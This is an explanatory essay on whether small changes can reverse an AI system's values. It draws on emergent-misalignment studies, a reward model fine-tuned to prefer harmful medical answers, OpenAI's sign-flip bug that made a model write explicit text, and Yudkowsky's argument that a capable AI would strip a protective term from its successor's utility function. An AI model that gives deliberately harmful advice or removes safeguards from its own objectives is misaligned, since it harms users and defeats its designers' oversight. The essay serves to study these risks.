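# What embedding geometry does and does not imply about value flips

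## What a value flip is and how models store concepts as vectors

A value flip is a change that leaves an AI system competently pursuing the opposite of a goal or disposition it had. The systems discussed here are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train them toward dispositions such as honesty and care, and the result is a list of billions of numbers called weights. Could a small change, to the weights or to something else, make a well-behaved model do the opposite of what its developers intended?

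People often use geometry to argue about this question. A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers that mark points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ordinary intuition is unreliable in spaces that large. Some of the geometric arguments are reassuring and others are alarming. To test them, we need to define "opposite" and "small" precisely and understand how a vector can represent a concept.

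### Reversal, loss and breakdown

A value flip is a reversal of one of a model's trained behaviors, or a coordinated reversal of many. Suppose developers have trained a model to give careful medical advice. A parent writes that her two-year-old had a first seizure with a fever this morning, and the model recommends seeing a doctor today. If only this behavior flipped, the model would explain, fluently and with plausible reasons, that the child needs no doctor, while its legal and financial advice stayed as sound as before. If many behaviors flipped together, it would give harmful advice on every subject, including savings and marriage. Other changes are damage rather than value flips. The model might lose the disposition, so that whether it recommends a doctor depends on how the parent words the question, or it might break down generally and produce garbled text. Such damage can be dangerous,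 but nothing in the system is directed at causing harm.

Training that reverses one of a model's behaviors may or may not reverse many others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect answers to health questions (fine-tuning is further training on a small, specific dataset). The model began to give malicious or illegal suggestions in reply to unrelated prompts, which did not happen after fine-tuning on correct answers. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models similarly trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, except that ordinary chat made up half of the data. Five of the six showed negligible misbehavior on unrelated questions.

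The loss of a value is easy to mistake for a flip. Fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this as a separate failure from emergent misalignment. A model that has stopped refusing does whatever the user wants, good or bad, and has no opposite goal. A careless grader may also count incoherent output as malice, so Wang and colleagues score incoherence separately.

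The clearest separation of flip from loss comes from a reward model, a network that developers use to score answers when training other models. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned one on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which they had labeled the harmful answer as the better one. They tested it on 799 pairs covering eight fields of advice, from medicine to home repair. The model scored the harmful answer higher in none of these pairs before fine-tuning and in 87.6% of them afterwards. Its score on a general benchmark fell from 83.8 to 78.5, still above that of another, unmodified reward model, so the change hardly counts as a breakdown.

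As a control, Puri and Prakash also applied the same procedure to 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled "better". The average lead of sound answers over harmful ones shrank from 37 points to 3, but the sound answer still scored higher in about nine pairs out of ten.

The flip did not extend to every kind of question. On open-ended questions, such as what to do as ruler of the world, the flipped model preferred the harmful answer in only 17% of pairs. On the benchmark's safety questions, it became less accurate but did not flip. Puri and Prakash conclude that the model had learned something narrower than harmfulness in general.

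### Activations, directions and cosines

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. An embedding is a vector that stands for a word, token or text. A static word embedding is the same wherever the word occurs, so the vector for "bad" is the same in "a bad idea" and "not bad at all". Each layer of the model then computes new vectors that do depend on the surrounding text. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

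Most current language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through a residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum, at each token position, of the starting vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads this sum and adds its own output to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 dimensions. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. Such a rotation preserves lengths and angles, so this discussion describes vectors in those terms.

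The basic tool is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing this sum by both vectors' lengths gives the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model had activations of just two numbers, and the direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, represented careful advice. The activation *h* = (4, 3) has length 5. Its dot product with *d* is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, so the cosine is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96, an angle of about 16°. The activation (−4, 3) has a dot product of zero with *d*, so it indicates neither careful nor careless advice. The activation (−4, −3) has a dot product of −4.8 and a cosine of −0.96.

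Subtracting 4.8*d* from *h* leaves (1.12, −0.84), which is perpendicular to *d*, so the concept is gone. Subtracting 4.8*d* again gives (−1.76, −4.68), with a reading of −4.8, and the part of *h* perpendicular to *d* is still unchanged. In this picture, removing a concept is halfway to reversing it. Negating the whole vector, by contrast, reverses everything it holds.

A reward model uses this arithmetic to compute its output. The reward is the dot product of a fixed vector *w* with the final activation at the last token, and a smaller angle to *w* means a higher reward. In the unmodified model, Puri and Prakash measured an average angle of 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones, which are cosines of about 0.21 and −0.05. The politeness control shrank this gap of 14.9° to 1.2°. The harmful fine-tunes reversed it, leaving harmful answers closer to *w* by 1.05° to 1.42°, while *w*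 itself barely moved. The flip was therefore a change of about 16° from the unmodified model's gap and about 2.5° from the control's.

A language model's middle layers have no such simple readout. Later layers transform what they receive, so a negative component along some direction does not necessarily produce the opposite behavior.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input or output that a model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this advice is risky". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the common working assumption that features correspond to directions, and that each activation is a sum of these directions weighted by how strongly each feature is present. A concept direction is a direction along which a concept varies. The assumption is a useful approximation, but Braun (2025),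 in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, judges the strong version, that all features are clean linear directions, almost certainly false. Researchers add steering vectors to activations to change a model's behavior. Braun computed these vectors from seven styles of prompt and found that, for the same behavior, they pointed in distinctly different directions but worked about equally well. So there may be no single vector whose negative represents the opposite of carefulness.

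A stream of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can store more features than that by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up every active feature that overlaps with it. Interference does little harm when features are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. As they made the features rarer, the networks went from storing two features at right angles to storing four as opposite pairs, and then all five as a pentagon. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two unrelated features share one dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. A decoder that assigns positive values to the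 first feature and negative values to the second errs only when both are active. If each is active independently 1% of the time, that happens on one input in ten thousand. Reasoning about flips from vectors alone is therefore risky, because the point opposite a concept can represent something unrelated to the concept's opposite.

Nobody has a list of a trained model's features, so researchers estimate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. Training favors accurate rebuilding and few nonzero entries. By mid-2024, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers had applied the method to models with billions of weights.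 Wang and colleagues applied an autoencoder with 2.1 million entries to GPT-4o and narrowed these down to the ten that most strongly control misalignment. Researchers choose the number of entries in advance, so it doesn't show how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues point to autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence of what an entry represents, and researchers get better evidence by changing the entry and seeing the model's behavior change.

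### Four senses of "small"

A change can be small in the source code, weights, activations or prompt, but its size in one is a poor guide to its size in the others. Putting a minus sign in front of *w* in the reward model above would change one character of code and about 4,000 of 8 billion weights, and it wouldn't change the activations at all. Yet it would turn *w* by 180°, the most any vector can turn, and reverse every ranking.

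Something close to this has happened. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an OpenAI project to train a model to continue stories in a positive tone. While reorganizing the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. A flipped reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the model stayed fluent while it learned to get the lowest possible ratings. Human raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished. Although the bug was a small change to the source code, it affected the model through a full training run, with all the changes to the weights that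 a run involves.

A change can be "small in the weights" because it alters few weights or because it takes few numbers to specify. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights planted chosen false biomedical facts while performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A planted false belief falls short of a value flip, since the model may still be disposed to give the best available answer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that emergent misalignment can also come from a single rank-1 adapter, which is the product of two trained vectors, added to a weight matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, but it can change every entry.

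The length of a change to an activation is uninformative on its own, so Wang and colleagues state the strength of their interventions relative to the typical length of an activation at the same layer. In the two-dimensional example, reversing the concept took a change of 9.6 to a vector of length 5, nearly twice its length. The average sound answer in the unmodified reward model has a cosine of 0.21 with *w*, so reversing the part along *w* would take a change of about two-fifths of its length.

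A single word in the prompt can be enough to change a model's behavior. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier experiments with models that are misaligned only when certain keywords or a certain context appear. The keyword selects between behaviors that training had already put into the weights.

### Random, accidental and chosen changes

The origin of a change matters as much as its size. A random change, such as independent noise added to every weight, has no relation to what the weights or activations encode. A chosen change comes from searching for an effect, as with the planted medical facts and the ten entries that Wang and colleagues picked out of 2.1 million.

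Some changes fall in between: nobody intended them, but they act on a meaningful part of the system, as the flipped reward sign did. The cause can even be physically random. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a cosmic ray that flips the sign of an AI's utility function, the quantity it acts to maximize. The effect is as structured as that of any bug, because the system was designed so that one sign controls everything it values.

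Fine-tuning on bad advice belongs partly to each of these categories. Someone chooses the data, but the spread to unrelated topics may surprise them, and researchers still dispute why narrow data generalizes so broadly. The spread is not a generic side effect of further training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that benign versions of the same datasets do not cause comparable misalignment, which is consistent with the politeness control. Training moves weights in whatever direction reduces error on the data, so a result about random directions does not automatically apply to it.

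According to the reassuring geometric argument, a random change in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so it almost never points toward the opposite of a model's values. Yudkowsky's version of the alarming claim is that a system optimizing a value function *V* is close, in the space of possible designs, to one optimizing −*V*.

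## What concentration of measure proves

In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. This theorem is one of a body of results called concentration of measure, which show that in many high-dimensional distributions, almost all points lie close to any set that holds half the probability. If half of such a space stood for bad behavior, nearly every point in the good half would be a short step from the bad half. This is compatible with the first result because a short step in the best direction moves a point much further toward the bad half than an equally short step in a random direction.

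### Random directions are almost perpendicular

Suppose we draw two vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions, independently and with every direction equally likely. The cosine of the angle between them is their dot product. Rotating the space changes no angles, so we can rotate it until the first vector is (1, 0, ..., 0). The dot product is then the first coordinate of the second vector.

By symmetry, that coordinate is negative as often as positive, so the cosine averages 0. The squares of the second vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and a typical angle is within about one degree of 90°. Vershynin derives the same result in *High-Dimensional Probability*.

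A small standard deviation doesn't rule out an occasional large cosine, so we also need a bound on the tails. Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, gives a proof that needs little more than a picture. The points of the sphere whose cosine with a fixed vector is at least *t* form a cap. Join the cap to the center of the sphere and the result is a cone, which takes up the same share of the solid ball as the cap does of the surface. For *t* up to about 0.7, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − *t*²), whose volume is (1 − *t*²)^(*d*/2) times that of the full ball. This is at most exp(−*dt*²/2), a bound that also holds for larger *t*. Counting one cap at each pole gives

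P(|cosine| > *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−*dt*²/2).

For *d* = 4,096 and *t* = 0.1, the exponent is −20.48 and the probability is below about 3 in a billion. In three dimensions, nine in ten pairs have a cosine with an absolute value above 0.1.

A random direction is far less likely to point toward the opposite. Suppose that any direction within 60° of the opposite pole counts. In three dimensions, a quarter of all directions qualify. *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek, 2024) gives an upper bound of ½ sin^(*d*−1) *r* on the share of directions within an angle *r* of the pole in *d* dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, that is less than 1 in 10^256 for the 60° cap. Directions within 85° of the pole, which are at least 5° closer to it than perpendicular, make up less than one ten-millionth of the total.

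The tail bound also explains how superposition can fit so many directions into one space. *N* random directions form about *N*²/2 pairs, each with a probability of at most 2 exp(−*dt*²/2) of overlapping by more than *t*. If *N* is below exp(*dt*²/4), these probabilities add up to less than 1, so some set of *N* directions must have no pair that overlaps by more than *t*. In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees room for about 28,000 directions with overlaps of up to 0.1, or about 6 × 10^17 with overlaps of up to 0.2.

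### Almost every point is near the boundary

The points on the unit sphere perpendicular to a chosen axis form an equator. A random point's height above or below the equator is its cosine with the axis, so the calculation above already shows that most points lie near the equator. Vershynin's book proves that as *d* grows, the cosine multiplied by √*d* approaches a standard normal distribution, so about 95% of points lie within 2/√*d* of the equator when *d* is large. For *d* = 4,096 this is 0.03, or less than 2° to either side. *Measure Concentration around Minimal Hypersurfaces* (2026) calls this the "fat equator effect": given enough dimensions, an arbitrarily thin strip around any equator contains nearly the whole sphere.

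No point is close to every equator, however. If the point itself is the north pole, the equator is 90° away. The result applies to an equator chosen without reference to the point. A point can be at distance 1 from the center and still lie very close to almost every flat slice through the center, because each of its 4,096 coordinates is typically only about 1/64 in size, but their squares add up to 1.

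The same thing happens with boundaries of any shape. Let *A* be any set that holds at least half the probability, and let *A*_ε be all the points within a distance ε of it. The concentration function records the worst case, meaning the largest share of points that *A*_ε could miss. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write it as

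α(ε) = sup {1 − μ(*A*_ε) : μ(*A*) ≥ ½},

where μ stands for probability and "sup" for the least upper bound over all such sets. If α shrinks quickly, every set of half the total size has nearly everything close by.

For the sphere, α can be calculated even though *A* could have any shape, because Paul Lévy proved that among sets of equal area, a cap grows the least when it expands by a given distance. The half-sized set whose expansion misses the most points is therefore a hemisphere, and the missed points form a cap around the opposite pole. Aubrun and colleagues show that α(ε) is at most ½ exp(−*d*ε²/2), where ε is the distance in radians along the surface. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one point in a billion lies more than 0.1 radians (about 6°) from *A*, however irregular *A* is.

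Ball restates this in terms of functions. If a score on the sphere never changes by more than the distance moved, it is within ε of its median at all but a fraction of at most 2 exp(−*d*ε²/2) of points. The score may differ by as much as 2 between opposite points, as height above the equator does between the poles, but random samples would almost never include these extremes.

The set *A* can even be much smaller than half the sphere. Suppose it occupies one millionth of a sphere in 4,096 dimensions. Expanding it by about 0.08 radians must already cover at least half the sphere. Otherwise, the uncovered part would be more than half the sphere, and by Lévy's theorem less than a millionth of all points would lie more than 0.08 radians from it. That is impossible, because all of *A* lies farther away than that, and *A* is a full millionth. Expanding by another 0.1 radians covers all but one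 point in a billion, so nearly every point is within about 10° of *A*.

### Random steps and aimed steps

If a point is at distance *r* from a flat boundary, the shortest step to the boundary goes straight toward it and has length *r*. A random step covers only about 1/√*d* of its length in that direction, so it must be about *r*√*d* long to cross. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 64 times longer. The alarming conclusion that almost every point is near the boundary is therefore compatible with the reassuring one that a random step must be much longer than a well-aimed one to cross it.

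In a Gaussian cloud, every coordinate of a point is an independent standard normal number. With 4,096 dimensions, nearly all the points lie about 64 from the center, but a typical point is only about 1 from any given flat boundary through the center. A step of about 1 straight toward that boundary is enough to reach it, whereas a step in a random direction has to be about 64 long.

The factor of 64 is a typical value. By the normal approximation, about 5% of random directions cross within 32 times the aimed distance, and half need more than 95 times that distance, even when the step can go backward or forward.

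In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) also cover the cases between random and aimed steps. If an attacker can choose the best step only within a random subspace of *m* dimensions, the factor is about √(*d*/*m*), compared with √*d* for a random step. With 1% of the dimensions, or 41 out of 4,096, the attacker needs a step about ten times as long as the best one in the full space, compared with 64 times for a random step, so a small amount of aim removes most of the protection that high dimension provides.

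The factor also depends on the boundary being nearly flat. If the good region were a small ball centered on the point, every direction would lead out of it equally fast, and random steps would be as effective as aimed ones. Fawzi and colleagues prove a version of their result for boundaries with limited curvature. At every point of the boundary, a ball must fit against it on either side without crossing it, and for a fully random step the ball's radius must be at least about 5*d* times the distance *r*. In 4,096 dimensions, the radius must be at least about 20,000 times the distance to the boundary, which is a demanding condition. They tested the formula on four combinations of image classifier and dataset, with subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions, and the average step needed was within 10% of the prediction.

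In Puri and Prakash's reward model, a change aimed along the reward direction *w* needs to be only two-fifths as long as an activation to reverse the activation's component in that direction. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, a random change would have to be roughly 27 times as long as the activation to do the same. Almost nothing of the original activation would survive such a change, so a breakdown is much more likely than a competent reversal.

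### What the theorems assume

All of this assumes that the points or steps are spread evenly over directions. Besides the uniform distribution on the sphere, Vershynin lists many others that concentrate in a similar way, including the standard Gaussian and the uniform distributions on a suitably scaled solid ball or cube. When the spread is uneven, both conclusions can fail. His formulas for the general case use the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its main axes. For vectors with mean zero, the typical dot product of two independent draws, relative to their average squared length, is 1/√*D*, where

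*D* = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

This *D* is called the participation ratio. It is one measure of effective dimension, the number of directions that carry most of the variance. If all 4,096 eigenvalues are equal, *D* is 4,096. If a single direction holds half the variance and the rest share the other half equally, *D* is about 4, and the typical relative dot product rises from 1/64 to 1/2. A typical point then lies about 0.7 of a vector length from a boundary that cuts across the dominant direction, so that boundary is no longer close, though boundaries across the other directions still are. Finding the size of these effects in language models requires measuring their activations.

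Equal variance in every direction still does not guarantee concentration. Vershynin describes a distribution that puts all its probability on *d* points, one on each axis at the same distance from the center. Its covariance is even and *D* equals *d*, but when *d* is 4,096, about one pair of draws in 4,096 is identical, which would be almost impossible under the tail bound for the sphere. If *A* consists of half of these points, each of the others is 90° away from all of it, so the claim that almost everything is near the boundary is false. Data that form tight clusters can behave like this. The theorem about image classifiers in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the share of points that might be safe by the peak density of the data relative to a uniform spread. If that peak is a billion times the uniform density, the guarantee for 0.1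 radians in 4,096 dimensions covers only about a fifth of the points.

The reassuring conclusion also assumes that the step is independent of the direction that matters. Gradient descent, the usual training method, violates this assumption by design. Before any harmful fine-tuning, sound answers in the reward model had an average cosine of 0.21 with *w*. For independent vectors of this dimension, that is about 13 standard deviations, with a probability below 1 in 10^38. The cosine was this large because training had shaped the activations and *w* to work together. The alarming conclusion also weakens without independence. "Almost every point" means almost every point drawn at random. Some points can be far from *A*, and a training process that searches for good behavior might settle on one of those.

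For a boundary to be near almost everything, the region behind it must also hold a large enough share of the probability. One millionth is enough in 4,096 dimensions, but the cap within 60° of a pole holds less than 1 in 10^256, and a typical point remains about 30° away from it. Crossing the equator therefore takes a much smaller move than getting near the opposite pole, and a point that has just crossed has a reading barely below zero. The theorem assumes a size for the bad region and can't be used to calculate it. Random directions are nearly perpendicular regardless of this assumption.

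Finally, we can't infer much about behavior from either conclusion unless the distance corresponds to something that matters. The formulas use ordinary straight-line or surface distance, which depends on the units of each coordinate. If we stretched one coordinate a hundredfold and adjusted the weights applied to it to compensate, the outputs would stay the same, but a boundary across that coordinate would be a hundred times farther away. The stretch would also change which steps count as random.

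Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. A random direction is almost perpendicular to both a direction *v* and its opposite, −*v*, whatever −*v* represents in the model. The theorem doesn't determine whether training produced a single axis running from careful to careless advice or gave careless advice its own direction at some other angle to *v*.

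Concentration of measure does provide a baseline for telling a learned relation from chance. In 4,096 dimensions, even a cosine of −0.1 between two concept directions is more than six standard deviations from zero. If the vectors would otherwise be evenly spread, something in training must have produced it. But if only a few directions carry most of the variance, the same cosine could easily arise by chance.

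## Arguments that opposite values are near or far

The theorems about random directions use ordinary geometric distance, by which *V* and −*V* are as far apart as two functions of the same size can be, with a cosine of −1. When Yudkowsky claims that a system optimizing *V* is close to one optimizing −*V*, he is measuring distance by how small a change to the design would turn the first system into the second. The reward model showed the same mismatch between the two measures, since one minus sign would turn *w* by 180°.

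### One sign apart

Yudkowsky wants to prevent what he calls hyperexistential catastrophes, outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone. He says designers should keep an AI well away, in the space of possible designs, from any system that would cause one. An AI that contains an exact description of human values, *V*, violates this principle. To choose good plans, it must estimate how much *V* each plan would produce, and the same knowledge is enough to search for the plan with the lowest estimate. A passage from Yudkowsky's fiction, reposted in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, makes the same point that the maximizer already has the knowledge to minimize your utility and lacks only the goal of doing so.

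A sign error is one way to get from *V* to −*V*, and extortion is another. If an AI knows which outcome is worst according to *V*, the most effective way to extort the AI is to threaten that outcome, and someone might carry out the threat.

Small errors sometimes reverse a message without garbling it. Brian Tomasik, who writes about risks of extreme suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, cites the 2016 theft of emails from John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. When an aide asked whether a password warning was real, a member of the campaign's IT staff replied that it was "a legitimate email". He had meant to type "illegitimate", and either the correct word or gibberish would have done no harm.

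Yudkowsky notes that a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that gives −34, yet nobody worries much about this. Engineers just try to prevent the error. He suspects that trying to prevent errors is also the best anyone can do about ordinary extinction risk, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from one that destroys it. Far fewer goals would lead to outcomes worse than extinction, since most simple goals would merely lead an AI to kill us. He therefore thinks designers can stay far away from those outcomes, in addition to guarding against errors.

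The argument assumes that the AI stores its values separately from the skills it uses to pursue them, and that those skills draw on the values through some point where one error would reverse all the values. A reward model has such a point. A language model's dispositions, knowledge and skills all come from the same weights, so we would need experiments to find out whether anything inside it plays the role of the reward's sign.

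### Patching the utility function

An obvious patch is to make the utility function score some other outcome even lower than human suffering, so that an AI with a flipped sign pursues that outcome instead. In Yudkowsky's version, the utility function is *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* treats a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string on it as the worst thing that could exist. Suppose that *V* ranges from −100 to 100 and that filling the universe with these papers would subtract 1,000. A correctly working AI makes no papers and scores 100. If the sign of *U* flips, the AI makes papers, because that scores 1,000 and making human life as bad as possible scores only 100. This would still kill everyone, but it would be no worse than an AI that turned the universe into paperclips.

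Yudkowsky rejects this patch because a capable AI would remove it. Nobody would ever write the string if *U* didn't single it out, so an AI that designs its own successor could make the string less likely to appear by leaving *W* out, and would score higher on *U* by doing so. He suggests instead choosing an event that we don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that the AI has a reason to keep *W*. *W* has to outweigh *V* after a flip, but Yudkowsky wants the AI to put only a little effort into preventing the event, and if a single event subtracts 1,000 points, the AI would already give up a whole point of *V* to make it 0.1 percentage points less likely.

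Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, is more optimistic. He proposes the same kind of addition as a defense against extortion. In his example, an agent that cares strongly about preventing a platinum sphere of exactly 42.82 cm will attract threats to build spheres instead of threats to kill. He accepts that the agent might want to drop the new goal later, but thinks it could commit to its modified values, for example by caring about keeping them, though he is unsure how to implement this. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016 and Yudkowsky arrived at a similar one independently. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) continues this work with language models and gives the example of an agent that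 cares about preventing money from being burned.

Even if the AI keeps *W*, the patch protects only against a flip of the whole sum. The forum user Anirandis asks what would happen if an error reversed only one part. With the numbers above, an AI maximizing −*V* + *W* would avoid the papers and score 100 by making human life as bad as possible.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI theorist, looked for a utility function whose opposite would not be bad. In one proposal, which Anirandis quotes, *X* is some trivial feature that the AI can set to 1 or −1, and *U* rates worlds from 0 to 1. The AI maximizes the product *XU*. If an error makes it minimize the product instead, it sets *X* to −1 and still makes *U* as high as possible. So reversing the sign of an explicit goal need not make it disastrous. Other small changes to Armstrong's design would still be dangerous. If someone swapped the labels "good"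 and "bad", *U* would become 1 − *U*, and the AI would seek the worst world whether it maximized or minimized the product.

### Leaving out the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky prefers to build a limited AI that carries out specific tasks and never represents human values in full. Such an AI would avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. It would contain no description of anything worse than death, so flipping the sign of its objective, even after removing some terms, would not single out such an outcome. Developers of early systems should therefore not try to teach them human values in general. If an AI does learn from human-labeled examples, he suggests giving death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label.

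Two readers' comments on Yudkowsky's page identify problems with an AI that can't tell extinction from something worse. Such an AI won't prefer extinction if those are the only options. On a smaller scale, it would not grant the wish of a severely ill person who begs to die. It is also hard to learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, because values are mostly comparisons. For example, finding out whether someone values freedom from pain requires comparing it with pain.

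Language models already contain the information that Yudkowsky would leave out, because their training text describes almost everything people fear. The remaining protection is that a model can represent an outcome without aiming at it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point about good outcomes in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a concept of goodness inside an AI need not drive its behavior, and they doubt that the concept closely matches real goodness. If they are right about the mismatch, the negative of that concept would not closely match the worst outcome either.

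### Distance and lost value

In a second alarming argument, each human value is a coordinate with a setting from −100 to 100. Suppose there are ten values, such as preventing cancer, preventing nuclear war and preserving biodiversity, and the ideal AI has each one set to the correct extreme. Flipping the sign of one value moves the AI 200 units from the ideal, and flipping all ten moves it 200 × √10, or about 632 units. One wrong sign therefore moves the AI almost a third of the way to the complete opposite of the ideal. The argument's conclusion is that this also loses about 30% of the value.

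The distances are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. By Pythagoras's theorem, flipping *k* of *n* values covers √(*k*/*n*) of the maximum distance. If the value of a world is the sum of its ten parts, each flip lowers it by a tenth of the range from best to worst, and *k* flips lower it by *k*/*n* of that range. After *k* flips, the cosine with the ideal is 1 − 2*k*/*n*.

| Values flipped, out of 10 | Distance from the ideal, as a share of the maximum | Distance from the opposite, as a share of the maximum | Share of the value range lost | Cosine with the ideal |
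|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 95% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 55% | 84% | 30% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 0 |
| 8 | 89% | 45% | 80% | −0.6 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | −1 |

After one flip, the AI is 32% of the maximum distance from the ideal and 95% of it from the opposite. The two distances don't add up to 100% because the first step is almost perpendicular to the line between the ideal and its opposite. An AI needs at least eight wrong signs to come within 60° of the opposite.

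One flip covers 71% of the distance when there are two values and 58% when there are three, and the additive loss falls from a half to a third. The argument is therefore also wrong that matters get worse with more dimensions, and that with three values a single flip could lose 70% of the value.

Another part of the argument is that many points can be nearly opposite to one another in a space with enough dimensions, as Hitler, Stalin and Churchill were each opposed to the other two. The suggested threshold for "nearly opposite" is within 30% of the maximum distance from the exact opposite. With that threshold, no three corners of the cube of settings can all be nearly opposite to one another, however many dimensions there are. Two corners that are both nearly opposite to a third are at most 60% of the maximum distance apart, and they would have to be at least 70% apart to be nearly opposite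 to each other. A high-dimensional space does have a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and these better describe three leaders who disagreed about different things.

The argument is right about one conclusion, that reversing something monstrous is unlikely to produce something good, because every value has to come out right and a partial reversal leaves some wrong. By the same reasoning, an accidental value flip is harder, since a good AI has to get every value wrong to become the exact opposite.

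Another fair objection is that value isn't additive. A world with excellent health and constant nuclear war isn't 90% as good as the ideal. If so, the loss depends on how the values combine, which we can't infer from the distance between the settings.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose designers program the ten values one by one, and each has an independent 2% chance of having the wrong sign. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and in most of those cases exactly one value is wrong. The chance of eight or more errors is about one in a trillion, and the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.02¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷.

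Now suppose that one shared factor sets all ten signs and has a 2% chance of being wrong. Each value is as likely to be wrong as before, but the errors always occur together. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one error from 18% to 2%, but it makes a complete flip plausible by raising its chance from 10⁻¹⁷ to 2%.

Even a rare shared cause of errors can make a complete flip much more likely. If one in a thousand of each value's sign errors came from a fault that reversed all ten values, a complete flip would have a probability of about 1 in 50,000, more than a trillion times the probability with independent errors. Ruling out a flip therefore requires showing that no common cause exists or that it is extremely rare, not just that errors are mostly independent.

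The participation ratio, which measures effective dimension, shows the same difference. It is 10 when the ten signs vary independently and equally, and 1 when they always flip together. In one dimension, the only wrong direction is the opposite one. The relevant dimension is that of the errors, so a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream and thousands of separate concepts can still be open to a complete flip if a single quantity controls how it uses them all.

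Values may share underlying factors in both people and machines. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, argues that evolution passed human motivation through a few bottlenecks, and that only this makes human values simple enough for an AI to learn. If so, the bottlenecks also make values easier to reverse, because a change at one affects everything downstream. In *The Evil Vector*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson interprets emergent misalignment as though fine-tuning had acted on a single "good versus evil" vector. But a shared direction wouldn't guarantee a value flip. Removing it might leave a model with no preference between good and evil, and different behaviors might depend on it to different degrees.

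### Could a sign error survive development?

OpenAI's accidental sign error, described earlier, prompted a long debate on the forum LessWrong about whether something similar could happen to a far more powerful AI. One reply in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* is that the probability seems near zero, because the sign would have to be wrong while almost everything else went right. The AI would have to be good at optimizing and have an accurate description of human values. Without that description, it would use people as fuel and building material.

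This reply is weaker than it seems. The conditions aren't independent, because developers work hard to meet most of them. If they succeed in building a capable AI that accurately represents human values, those conditions are already met, and the outcome depends on whether they catch the sign error. The reply is stronger for an AI with a crude picture of human values. Flipping such a system would produce something strange, and the result might be lethal without being the outcome anyone fears most.

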